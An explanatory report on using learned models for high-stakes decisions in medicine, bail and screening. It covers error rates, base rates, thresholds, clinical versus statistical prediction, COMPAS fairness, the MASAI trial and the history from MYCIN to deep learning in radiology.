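# Learned models in high-stakes decisions: the case for and against, and how experience changes practitioners' views

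## What is a learned model, and what makes a decision high-stakes?

A learned model is a computer program fitted to data. A person chooses the program's general form, and a fitting procedure sets the details from past cases. Doctors use learned models to estimate whether a tumour is malignant, courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, and banks to spot fraudulent card payments. Child-protection agencies use them to screen referrals, and engineers build them into cars and propose them for aircraft. Many of these uses involve high-stakes decisions, in which a single error can do serious harm that is hard to undo. The dispute over whether to use learned models for such decisions rests on a few ideas from statistics and decision theory, most of which require only arithmetic.

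### How a model learns from cases

Fitting a model starts with a set of past cases. Each has inputs, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model is meant to predict, such as whether the patient had a stroke within a year. Rudin and Carlson (2019) describe the usual procedure in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*. A loss function measures how far each prediction falls from its label, and the procedure searches for the version of the model that minimizes the average loss plus a penalty for complexity. The penalty is needed because a flexible enough model can match its training cases perfectly by reproducing their random quirks, which is called overfitting. Rudin and Carlson compare overfitting to predicting the price of a house whose sale price is already in the database.

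To catch this, builders hold some cases back, fit the model on the rest, and score it on the held-out ones. The score is a fair estimate of performance on new cases only if the new cases come from the same population as the old. The theory makes that assumption too. In the simplest theorem that Rudin and Carlson give, a procedure picks one model from a stock of $N$ candidates after seeing $n$ cases, all drawn independently from one population. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen model's true error exceeds its error on the training cases by no more than

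$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With a million candidates and $\delta$ at 5%, the bound is about 3 percentage points for 10,000 cases and 29 for 100. Real training data almost never meet the assumption exactly, as Rudin and Carlson concede, though models usually work when the mismatch is small.

The simplest learned models are risk scores. For example, the ATRIA score, which Rudin and Carlson reproduce, predicts stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The model fits on a card, and a doctor uses it by adding up whole-number points for age and other risk factors. A higher total means a higher risk of stroke.

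A deep network passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic and can have millions of adjustable numbers. Networks for images usually slide small filters across the picture, so they detect an edge or a texture the same way wherever it appears. Later layers combine the results. Labelled medical images are scarce, so developers often train a network on ordinary pictures first and then adjust it on scans. Rudin and Carlson call this step critical to the expert-level results in diabetic eye disease and breast cancer.

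A general-purpose language model is also a deep network, trained on large amounts of text. People can ask it to do many tasks, such as summarising a patient's record or recommending whether to admit the patient. They can use it for a decision without first fitting it to labels for that decision. This makes it quick to put to work, but no held-out set of cases exists for that decision until somebody assembles one.

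### Counting errors

A model that answers a yes-or-no question can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a negative case that the model flags, and a false negative is a positive case that it doesn't flag. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it doesn't. Most models produce a probability, so someone must choose a threshold, the probability above which the model flags a case.

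*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers fitted it on 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012, and a later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of those 434 and missed 20, a sensitivity of 95%. It also flagged 164 of the 460 women with benign tumours, so its specificity was 64%.

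A model's probabilities also need checking. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies: of the cases given 20%, about 20% should turn out positive. ADNEX ranked patients well, giving the higher probability to the woman with the malignant tumour in 91% of random pairs where only one woman had one. But the study had 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities added up to. A model can rank patients well even if its probabilities are badly wrong. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the ranking unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Less extreme cases occur in practice. The essay *Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?* disputes one team's claim that its deep network for finding hospital patients near the end of life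 was reasonably calibrated, because patients with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk below 10%.

### Base rates

The probability that an alarm is correct depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the cases the model evaluates. Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 10,000 patients, of whom 1% are ill. It flags 90 of the 100 ill patients and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

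Most people, including doctors, expect a much higher figure. *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* reports an experiment in which physicians had to work out the share of alarms that were correct (the positive predictive value) in problems of this kind. They succeeded in only 10% of cases when the problems were stated as probabilities, and in 46% when they were stated as counts of people, as in the paragraph above. The change of wording helped a lot, but more than half of the answers were still wrong.

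In a clinic where 10% of patients are ill, half of the same model's alarms would be right, with sensitivity and specificity unchanged. The share of correct alarms measured in one hospital is therefore a poor guide to the share in another. Probabilities have the same problem, but they can be corrected. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) proved a formula for converting a correct probability from one base rate to another, assuming that ill patients look the same at both base rates, as do healthy ones. A patient with a 50% probability of being ill where half of all patients are ill would have a 1% probability where only 1% are.

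### When to act on a prediction

An alarm that is right one time in twelve sounds useless. Whether it is depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a patient is ill. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false positive and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative, each counted as the extra cost over the right decision for the same patient. Treating is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Leaving the patient alone is a mistake with probability $p$, at an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Treating is the cheaper course when the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

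$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so neither needs a monetary value. Elkan derives the rule in a more general form and notes that a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) had already used similar reasoning in medicine to derive two thresholds, one for ordering a test and one for treating without it.

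The rule also works in reverse, so a threshold implies how someone weighs the two kinds of error. If a man would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer but not at any lower risk, then, by the reasoning in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Any threshold in use implies a judgement like this, even if nobody made it deliberately. The usual 10% threshold for ADNEX means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each malignant tumour that gets one. These judgements vary a lot, and more data on tumours would not remove the differences. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, which means accepting up to nineteen needless operations at the lowest threshold and one and a half at the highest.

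*Is Medicine Mesmerized by Machine Learning?* concludes that model builders should supply a probability and let doctor and patient choose the threshold together, because only their conversation can establish how bad each kind of error would be. This seems right where such a conversation takes place, but somebody has to set the threshold for a hospital ward alarm in advance. In either case, the threshold is only as reliable as the model's calibration. A doctor with a threshold of 4.8% will not treat patients whose predicted risk is 4%, even if their true risk is 8%.

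The model is right about 9,000 of the 10,000 patients, an accuracy of 90%. A program that never raised an alarm would be right about 9,900, an accuracy of 99%, but would miss all 100 ill patients. The model misses only 10 of them but raises 990 false alarms. If a missed case is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the model's errors do as much harm as 10 × 20 + 990 = 1,190 false alarms and the silent program's as much as 2,000, so the model is better. If a missed case is only five times as harmful, the totals are 1,040 and 500, and the patients would be better off without the model. The two are equally harmful when a missed case is 11 times as bad as a false alarm. The accuracy figures are the same whatever the ratio, so accuracy alone cannot settle whether a model suits a decision.

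Van Calster and colleagues extend the point to all purely statistical measures, arguing that good ranking and calibration do not justify the claim that a model can aid decisions about surgery. The model must also do better than treating everyone or treating no one, when missed cancers and needless operations are weighted in a way clinicians accept. ADNEX meets this standard. If one missed cancer counts as nine needless operations, its errors among the 894 women are equivalent to 344 needless operations, compared with 460 for advanced surgery on all of them and 3,906 for advanced surgery on none. Its advantage over operating on everyone is much smaller than its 95% sensitivity might suggest.

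### What raises the stakes

The formula reduces all harm to two numbers. Four features of a decision help show what those numbers must include: how serious an error is, whether anyone can undo it, how often the decision recurs, and who bears the harm.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which national regulators agree on common terms, notes that there is no consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. Its *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) therefore suggests setting that probability to 1 and rating how bad the result would be, from negligible to catastrophic.

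The stakes of a decision depend partly on whether it can be undone. A bank can later put through a payment it wrongly refused, but a surgeon cannot put back a healthy ovary. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a mandatory federal questionnaire of 106 questions, sorts automated administrative decisions into four levels of impact, based partly on how long their effects last and whether they are reversible. An earlier version placed reversible and brief decisions at the lowest level and irreversible and perpetual ones at the highest. Officials who do not know the answer to a question must pick the option with the lowest score, so a system can appear safer because officials know less about it.

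How often a model is used matters because all its copies share the same faults. A model that misjudges one kind of patient harms those patients everywhere it runs, while a doctor who makes the same mistake harms only their own patients. At a rate of one serious error per thousand decisions, a million decisions would include serious errors affecting a thousand people.

Decisions also differ in who bears the harm. A bank loses money on much of the fraud it fails to stop, so it has a reason to get its threshold right. When a hospital, court or child-protection agency sets a threshold, the harm from errors falls mostly on patients, defendants and children. The US government's definition of "high-impact" AI also focuses on the person affected. Kupor (2026) explains to federal agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that the definition covers outputs that serve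 as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on such things as civil rights, access to employment, or health and safety. This is wider than "high-stakes" as used here, because it includes hiring decisions, and a rejected applicant can often apply elsewhere. Choosing which advertisement to show somebody ranks low on every feature except frequency. It falls at the low end of the contrast between low-stakes and high-stakes machine learning that Rudin has used to argue for readable models.

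### Advising, sorting and deciding

The same model can be used in different roles, and its errors do different damage in each. In an advisory role, a person weighs its output with other evidence and then decides. In a sorting role, its output sets the order in which people look at cases, for example by moving a scan with a suspected brain bleed to the top of a radiologist's list. In an automatic role, its output takes effect before anyone approves it, as when software reads a glucose monitor and adjusts a patient's insulin.

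Sorting is often the mild middle option, although a patient wrongly placed at the bottom of the list still has to wait. It can also amount to deciding. IMDRF describes software that files normal findings on its own and sends only the abnormal ones to a clinician. The software makes the decision for every patient it clears, so a clinician reviews its false positives but not its false negatives.

Regulators consider both the software's role in care and the seriousness of the patient's condition. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) distinguishes three roles: treating or diagnosing, driving the next step in care (which includes triage), and informing care. A table from the FDA, the US medical device regulator, combines these roles with the seriousness of the condition to give four categories. Software that diagnoses a critical condition is in category IV, the highest. Software that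 only informs the care of a critical condition is in category II, as is software that diagnoses a non-serious one.

A model's role on paper may differ from its role in practice. Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office, tells agencies to ask where the justification for a decision actually comes from. If officials approve a model's screening of job applicants without reading the applications, the model's output is a principal basis for the decision, regardless of its official role.

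### Builders and users

In this report, a practitioner is someone who builds learned models or uses them at work. Builders are the engineers and statisticians who choose the training cases, the label and the form of the model. Users are the doctors, judges, caseworkers and pilots who receive its output. A builder sees error rates over thousands of cases but seldom meets the people concerned, while a user sees one case at a time and may never learn how it turned out. IMDRF separates specialist users from general practitioners, nurses and lay people, and asks whether a piece of software lets someone attempt a task they could not have done without it. A radiologist can check a model's reading of a scan against the scan itself, but a community health worker with the same software usually cannot.

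Patients and defendants are not practitioners, even though the decisions are about them. When a hospital's own staff retrain a purchased model on data from local patients, a kind of change that IMDRF classes as user-driven, they are builders for that part of their work. They are then responsible for testing the retrained model on held-out cases.

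## Can learned models decide better than people?

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with formulas decades before deep networks existed, and their results are still the broadest evidence for letting a model decide. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that compared the two methods. A person makes a clinical prediction by judging the facts of a case, while a statistical prediction comes from a formula that combines those facts. The formula's weights are usually fitted to past cases, which makes it a simple learned model.

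### Judges against formulas

Grove and Meehl report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) that about 20 studies had compared formulas with human judgment by 1954, and that the formula did at least as well in every one. Grove and other colleagues later pooled 136 studies from medicine, psychology and education in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while people did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. When accuracy is tied, the formula is still preferable because it is cheaper to run and gives the same answer to the same facts every time.

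Formulas can predict better than people even when their weights aren't fitted to data. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared predictions of how teachers in the University of Oregon's psychology department would rate its graduate students some years after admission. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the teachers' later ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. A formula fitted to test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college reached .38 on students not used in the fitting. When Dawes put the same three measures on a common scale and added them up, the correlation was .48. The committee's figure is imprecise because it covers only 23 of the 111 students, but formulas also predicted better than people in the other studies Dawes lists.

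| What was predicted | Human judges, average | Fitted formula, new cases | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | .28 | .46 | .34 |
| First-year grades, judges from Illinois | .33 | .57 | .60 |
| First-year grades, judges from Oregon | .37 | .57 | .60 |
| Later ratings by teachers at Oregon | .19 | .38 | .48 |

Dawes's explanation is that experts know which facts matter and in which direction, but are bad at combining them. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, expert doctors recorded the features of biopsies from 193 patients and then rated how severe each case was overall. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did predict survival.

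Equal weights work because moderate changes in the weights barely change the ranking. Take two uncorrelated facts, $X$ and $Y$, each with a variance of 1. One formula counts $Y$ double and the other counts $X$ double, yet their correlation is still

$$\frac{\operatorname{cov}(X+2Y,\;2X+Y)}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{5}}=\frac{2+2}{5}=0.8$$

Weights fitted to a sample pick up its noise, and Dawes estimates that they need 15 to 20 cases per input before they predict better than equal weights. Human judgement is noisy too. A formula fitted to imitate a particular judge usually predicted outcomes better than the judge did, apparently because it applied the judge's policy more consistently.

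Critics often replied that the studies had used the wrong judges. Dawes answers that the critics had 25 years to produce better ones. Of 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell neurosis from psychosis, five beat a formula that weighted its inputs equally, and none beat the fitted formula.

A more serious limitation is that the formulas did not predict very well either. A university dean dismissed correlations of .4 for a formula and .2 for a committee by saying that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that nobody had shown the rest to be predictable by any means. That is a good reason to prefer the formula to the committee, but a weaker reason to let either decide someone's future if the decision can be postponed or softened.

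### The broken leg

Meehl allowed one important exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the formula. Broken legs are rare in the past data, and nobody thought to make them an input.

The exception is sound, but it helps only people who can recognise a broken leg. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding the cinema formula helps only if the professor stays at home on more than half of the evenings when it is overridden, which is over five times his usual rate. People acting on a vague feeling that tonight is different will rarely be right that often. Bail judges also seem to fall short. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they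 overrode it.

Exceptions also harm the people passed over. Dawes points out that when a committee admits a low-scoring applicant for a special talent, it rejects a higher-scoring one, who may have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

Dawes acknowledged that the Oregon study had no data on how rejected applicants would have done, because teachers could rate only the students the committee had admitted. Bail decisions leave the same gap, and the stakes are higher. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. If the defendant is jailed, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. This is called the selective-labels problem because the outcome, or label, exists only for cases that a person decided in a certain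 way.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a model's predictions with judges' bail decisions, using about 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The model combined many small decision trees to predict failure to appear in court, the risk that New York law told judges to consider. Its inputs included the charge and the defendant's age and criminal record, but not race. Judges had released about three-quarters of the defendants, and about 15% of those released failed to appear. Among the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, judges had released nearly half, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

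The numbers for the riskiest defendants suggest that judges were missing something, but they don't yet prove that the model would choose better. A judge may jail a man because he seems drunk or threatening in court, something his record doesn't show. Estimating his risk from released men with the same record would then make him look safer than he is, and the model's recommendation to release him would look better than it is.

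To get round this, the researchers used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers start with the lenient judges' 90, whose outcomes are all on record, and remove the 10 the model rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. That leaves 80, the same number the strict judges released. If fewer of the model's 80 miss their court dates, the model has chosen better than the strict judges. Nobody has to guess what a jailed defendant would have done, because the comparison uses only recorded outcomes. The model did better than the strict judges in this comparison.

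The study's headline estimates are larger but require more assumptions. In a simulation covering all the judges, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here means failing to appear in court, although arrests for every category of crime, including violent crime, also fell in the simulation. The model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. To produce these figures, the researchers had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants, starting from those of released defendants with similar records. They report that large gains remain after accounting for information that judges might have seen but the data lacked. The direction of the result seems well supported, but the exact percentages are less certain. No judge in the study used the model, and a judge who did might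 have overridden it.

### COMPAS and the lay people

Other evidence from the courts is less favorable to learned models. COMPAS is a commercial risk score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2018 Dressel and Farid compared it with 400 people recruited online, most of whom presumably knew little about criminal justice. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) reports that the participants were right 62% of the time on average and COMPAS 65%. Dressel and Farid also fitted a model with only two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, which was right about 67% of the time.

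None of these figures is impressive. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same 1,000 defendants and reported that 47.6% of them reoffended, so always predicting that a defendant would not reoffend would have been right 52% of the time. The paper confirmed that COMPAS did no better than lay people. Three general-purpose language models from 2024, not trained for the task, came within two percentage points of COMPAS on average, though they predicted reoffending more often than it happened.

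Dawes would have expected the two-variable model's result, since a few well-chosen inputs usually capture most of what is predictable. The lay people's score is harder to reconcile with the older studies. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* offers a plausible explanation. It found nearly the same result when it repeated the experiment under similar conditions, but on three other datasets the algorithms beat the people. The gap was especially wide when participants were no longer told after each answer whether they had been right. The original participants had constant feedback and a few relevant facts already selected for them, whereas judges have a thick file and may never hear how a case turned out. Dressel and Farid's result is therefore a strong argument against paying for COMPAS when two numbers would do as well, but much weaker evidence on whether a formula can beat a judge.

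### A randomised trial in breast screening

All of this evidence concerns predictions. The most direct way to find out whether people end up better off is to assign them at random to decisions made with or without a model. The MASAI trial did this for breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. According to Lund University, the AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. A radiologist still read every image, so the trial compared radiologists working with and without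 a model.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The numbers of readings and of cancers found at screening come from an earlier report on the trial by Hernström and colleagues (2025).

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
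| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The clearest gain is in workload. Radiologists made 44% fewer readings, and the women did not pay for it with more false alarms.

Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) described the result for interval cancers as a 12% reduction, which correctly describes the difference between the two rates. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and a gap at least this large would turn up about two times in five if AI made no difference. The trial's designers had set out to show only that AI support was at most 20% worse than double reading, and the result narrowly met that standard. The group with AI also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive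 (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or had spread into nearby tissue (38 against 48). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive only.

Sensitivity, which counts interval cancers as missed, rose by more than chance would easily explain. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 with AI and 93 without). If the interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have reached 78%, so about two-thirds of the gain comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Many of the women with these extra cancers probably benefited from earlier treatment. Some of the tumours might have been left until the next round without harm, and a few might never have caused illness. Two years of follow-up cannot separate these groups, and the trial did not measure whether fewer women died.

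England has begun a much larger trial, EDITH, which is to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### The cost of refusing a better model

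If a model makes fewer harmful errors than the people it would assist or replace, rejecting it also does harm, because people will go on making their usual mistakes. At MASAI's rates, a programme that screened a million women without AI would miss about 1,400 cancers that it could have found at that round. If the bail estimates are right, up to 42 of every 100 jailed defendants could have waited at home without any increase in missed court dates. Supporters of driverless cars make the same argument from Waymo's crash record. Dawes argued from professional ethics, calling it "cheating the people we serve" to decide by intuition when simple addition does better.

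The harm from not using a better model is easy to overlook because nobody can identify its victims. A model's mistakes are recorded, but a patient whom a better model would have saved can't be told apart from other patients who died. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors. As far as he knew, no clinician had ever outperformed the formula, so the method the hospital went back to probably made more errors.

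The argument is strong when the model does better than people in actual use, on the outcomes people care about, with each error weighted by the harm it does. Neither accuracy on old records nor a simulation establishes that. The bail study is therefore a better reason to run a trial than to replace the judge.

### What a better average can hide

A model that improves decisions on average can still leave some people worse off. It might prevent 30 ordinary mistakes and introduce 10 new ones that no doctor would make. If the new mistakes are no worse than the old ones and all patients are equally likely to suffer them, every patient has better odds with the model, and it is hard to see an objection to using it. But the average is the wrong measure if the new mistakes are far more severe or fall mainly on one group.

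COMPAS is the best-known case of uneven errors. The news organisation ProPublica examined its risk scores for more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County. According to *Algorithmic fairness* (2025), Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be classed as higher risk, while White defendants who did reoffend were classed as low-risk almost twice as often as Black ones.

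A score can produce this pattern even if it treats identical records the same in both groups. Suppose 50 of every 100 people in one group reoffend, and 25 of every 100 in another. In both groups, the score flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 50 who would not have reoffended. In the second it flags 25 people, 10 of them wrongly, which is 13% of the 75 who would not have reoffended. As long as the base rates differ and the score raises some false alarms, equalising the rate of wrongful flags must make at least one of the other two measures unequal. Someone has to choose which inequality to accept, even if the score has a higher overall accuracy.

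Human decisions are also uneven across groups, so a model has to be compared, for each group, with the people who would otherwise decide. In the bail simulation, the model's decisions had smaller racial disparities than the judges' decisions. But if a model does worse than doctors for one group of patients, those patients have a good reason to refuse it, however well it does for everyone else.

Trials can answer much of this if their designers plan to count the outcomes that matter to the people concerned, record how severe the errors were, and name in advance the groups whose results they will report. MASAI did part of this. Its gain in sensitivity was similar across ages and breast densities, and appeared for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the ducts or lobules where they began. A trial could also settle the bail question without guesswork about jailed defendants. If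 courts were randomly assigned to use the model or not, researchers could compare the total numbers of people jailed and court dates missed in each group.

Rare errors are harder to detect, even in a very large trial. Suppose a fault made an AI system miss a cancer in one woman in 10,000. In MASAI, that would have added about five interval cancers to the AI group, while chance alone typically shifts the difference between the two groups by about 13. In an evenly split trial the size of England's, with Sweden's interval cancer rate, the fault would add about 35, and chance would typically shift the difference by about 34.

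## How did early enthusiasm give way to caution?

Long before trials like MASAI, doctors were hearing that computers would soon take on some of their thinking. In 1964 the inventor Vladimir Zworykin warned that medical data were outgrowing any one person's memory (Greene and Lea, 2019, *Digital Futures Past*). Schwartz (1970, *Medicine and the Computer*) predicted that by 2000 computers would augment the intellectual work of doctors and in some cases largely replace it. Seventeen years after making that prediction, he and two co-authors conceded that few programs, if any, were acting as consultants to doctors, and tried to explain why (Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, 1987, *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*).

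### MYCIN

The best-known early program was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others built at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics for serious infections. Its builders wrote its knowledge by hand as if-then rules, with the help of specialists, so it was not a learned model. To choose a treatment, the program looked for rules that would establish whether a harmful organism was present, then for the facts those rules needed, and asked the doctor for any missing ones. Programs that imitate a specialist in this way became known as expert systems.

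Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program more carefully than most builders test theirs today. A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis. The program, five Stanford specialists and three less experienced people each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

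| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases where most judges approved, out of 10 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the test is stronger evidence that it matched the specialists than that it surpassed them. Everyone's ratings were low partly because the judges disagreed. In one case, two of them rejected the tuberculosis drugs that most of the others wanted. The patients' own doctors never missed a treatable organism either, but they did so by prescribing heavily. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those a single drug or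 none would have been enough.

No hospital ever used MYCIN in routine care. Its builders had meant to test it on the wards, but according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their 1984 book on the project, they never did, and they retired its medical knowledge base in 1978. Another chapter, *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, gives the reasons. Most doctors seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. A doctor who wanted advice would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer questions, many of them about laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. A session could have taken half an hour or more. Two of the project's infectious-disease experts were also leaving Stanford, money was hard to find, and the builders preferred to work on new problems in computer science.

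MYCIN's builders predicted that doctors would reject it. Nobody found out whether they were right, but the builders acted on the prediction when they designed their next program, ONCOCIN, which helped with chemotherapy and replaced a form that doctors already had to fill in by hand. ONCOCIN took five to seven minutes to use at a terminal, and Stanford's cancer clinic began limited use of it in May 1981. Meanwhile, MYCIN's rules went out of date. Within five years, a new group of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's rules did not cover those drugs.

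### The expert-system boom

MYCIN's success on paper helped start a commercial boom. In the early 1980s large companies set up AI groups, and newspapers ran front-page stories saying expert systems would transform society. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, telephoned companies to follow up a set of commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. Most had fallen out of use by 1992, although about a third were thriving. Forecasters had put the market at $4 billion, but it turned out to be about a tenth of that.

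Gill found that the systems had mostly been abandoned because users had not accepted them, developers had left, companies had changed their priorities, or nobody had managed the move from building the system to maintaining it. Technical and economic failures were less common causes. MYCIN's history closely matches this pattern. Schwartz and colleagues put more of the blame on the technology, at least in medicine. They argued that each new rule could interact with the others in ways its author had not foreseen, and that a field as broad as internal medicine might be impossible to write down in rules. They also noticed that most of the successes were in tasks such as finding faults in telephone lines, where a missed fault does less harm than a missed diagnosis.

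Learned models avoid much of the difficulty that Schwartz and colleagues described, because nobody has to write thousands of rules or predict how they will interact. The difficulties that Gill and MYCIN's builders described have little to do with rules, so they can also affect a deep network. It can require data that a busy doctor has to type in, provide answers that nobody needs, or keep recommending outdated drugs after its developers have moved to other jobs.

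In 1996 Coiera judged that AI in medicine had not succeeded, if success meant affecting medical practice. By then many researchers avoided the label "artificial intelligence". Shortliffe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, recalls that funding had dropped for anything with that name, and that machine learning researchers met under the heading "knowledge discovery in databases".

### Hinton and the radiologists

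Deep networks brought the enthusiasm back. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of their pioneers, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, although he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that neither of the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected, and that he himself found the argument compelling.

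Ten years later the United States had about 10% more radiologists, and their average salary had reached $571,000, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026, and about a fifth had been open for more than 60 days. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its radiology staff by 55% between 2016 and 2025. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025.

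Gans distinguishes Hinton's forecast that machines would read scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice was clearly bad, because interpreting images takes only about a third of a radiologist's time. Most available models detect only one finding in one kind of image, so a day's work would require dozens of them. Radiologists' caseloads also rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

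The forecast itself held up better. In 2026, Knowable Magazine wrote that doctors had a machine that matched or exceeded their performance. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, was more guarded. He said in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* (2026) that on chest and bone X-rays in emergency departments, AI is about as good as an ordinary radiologist but worse than a specialist in the area. The growth in jobs doesn't show who is right, because the American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Hospitals would have needed radiologists even if the software had been perfect.

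Palazón also says that AI creates more work than it removes, because it raises false alarms, such as flagging a nipple as a possible tumour. The radiologists in MASAI had less to read because the software replaced most second readings. An emergency department that adds software to its usual procedure gets extra findings to check.

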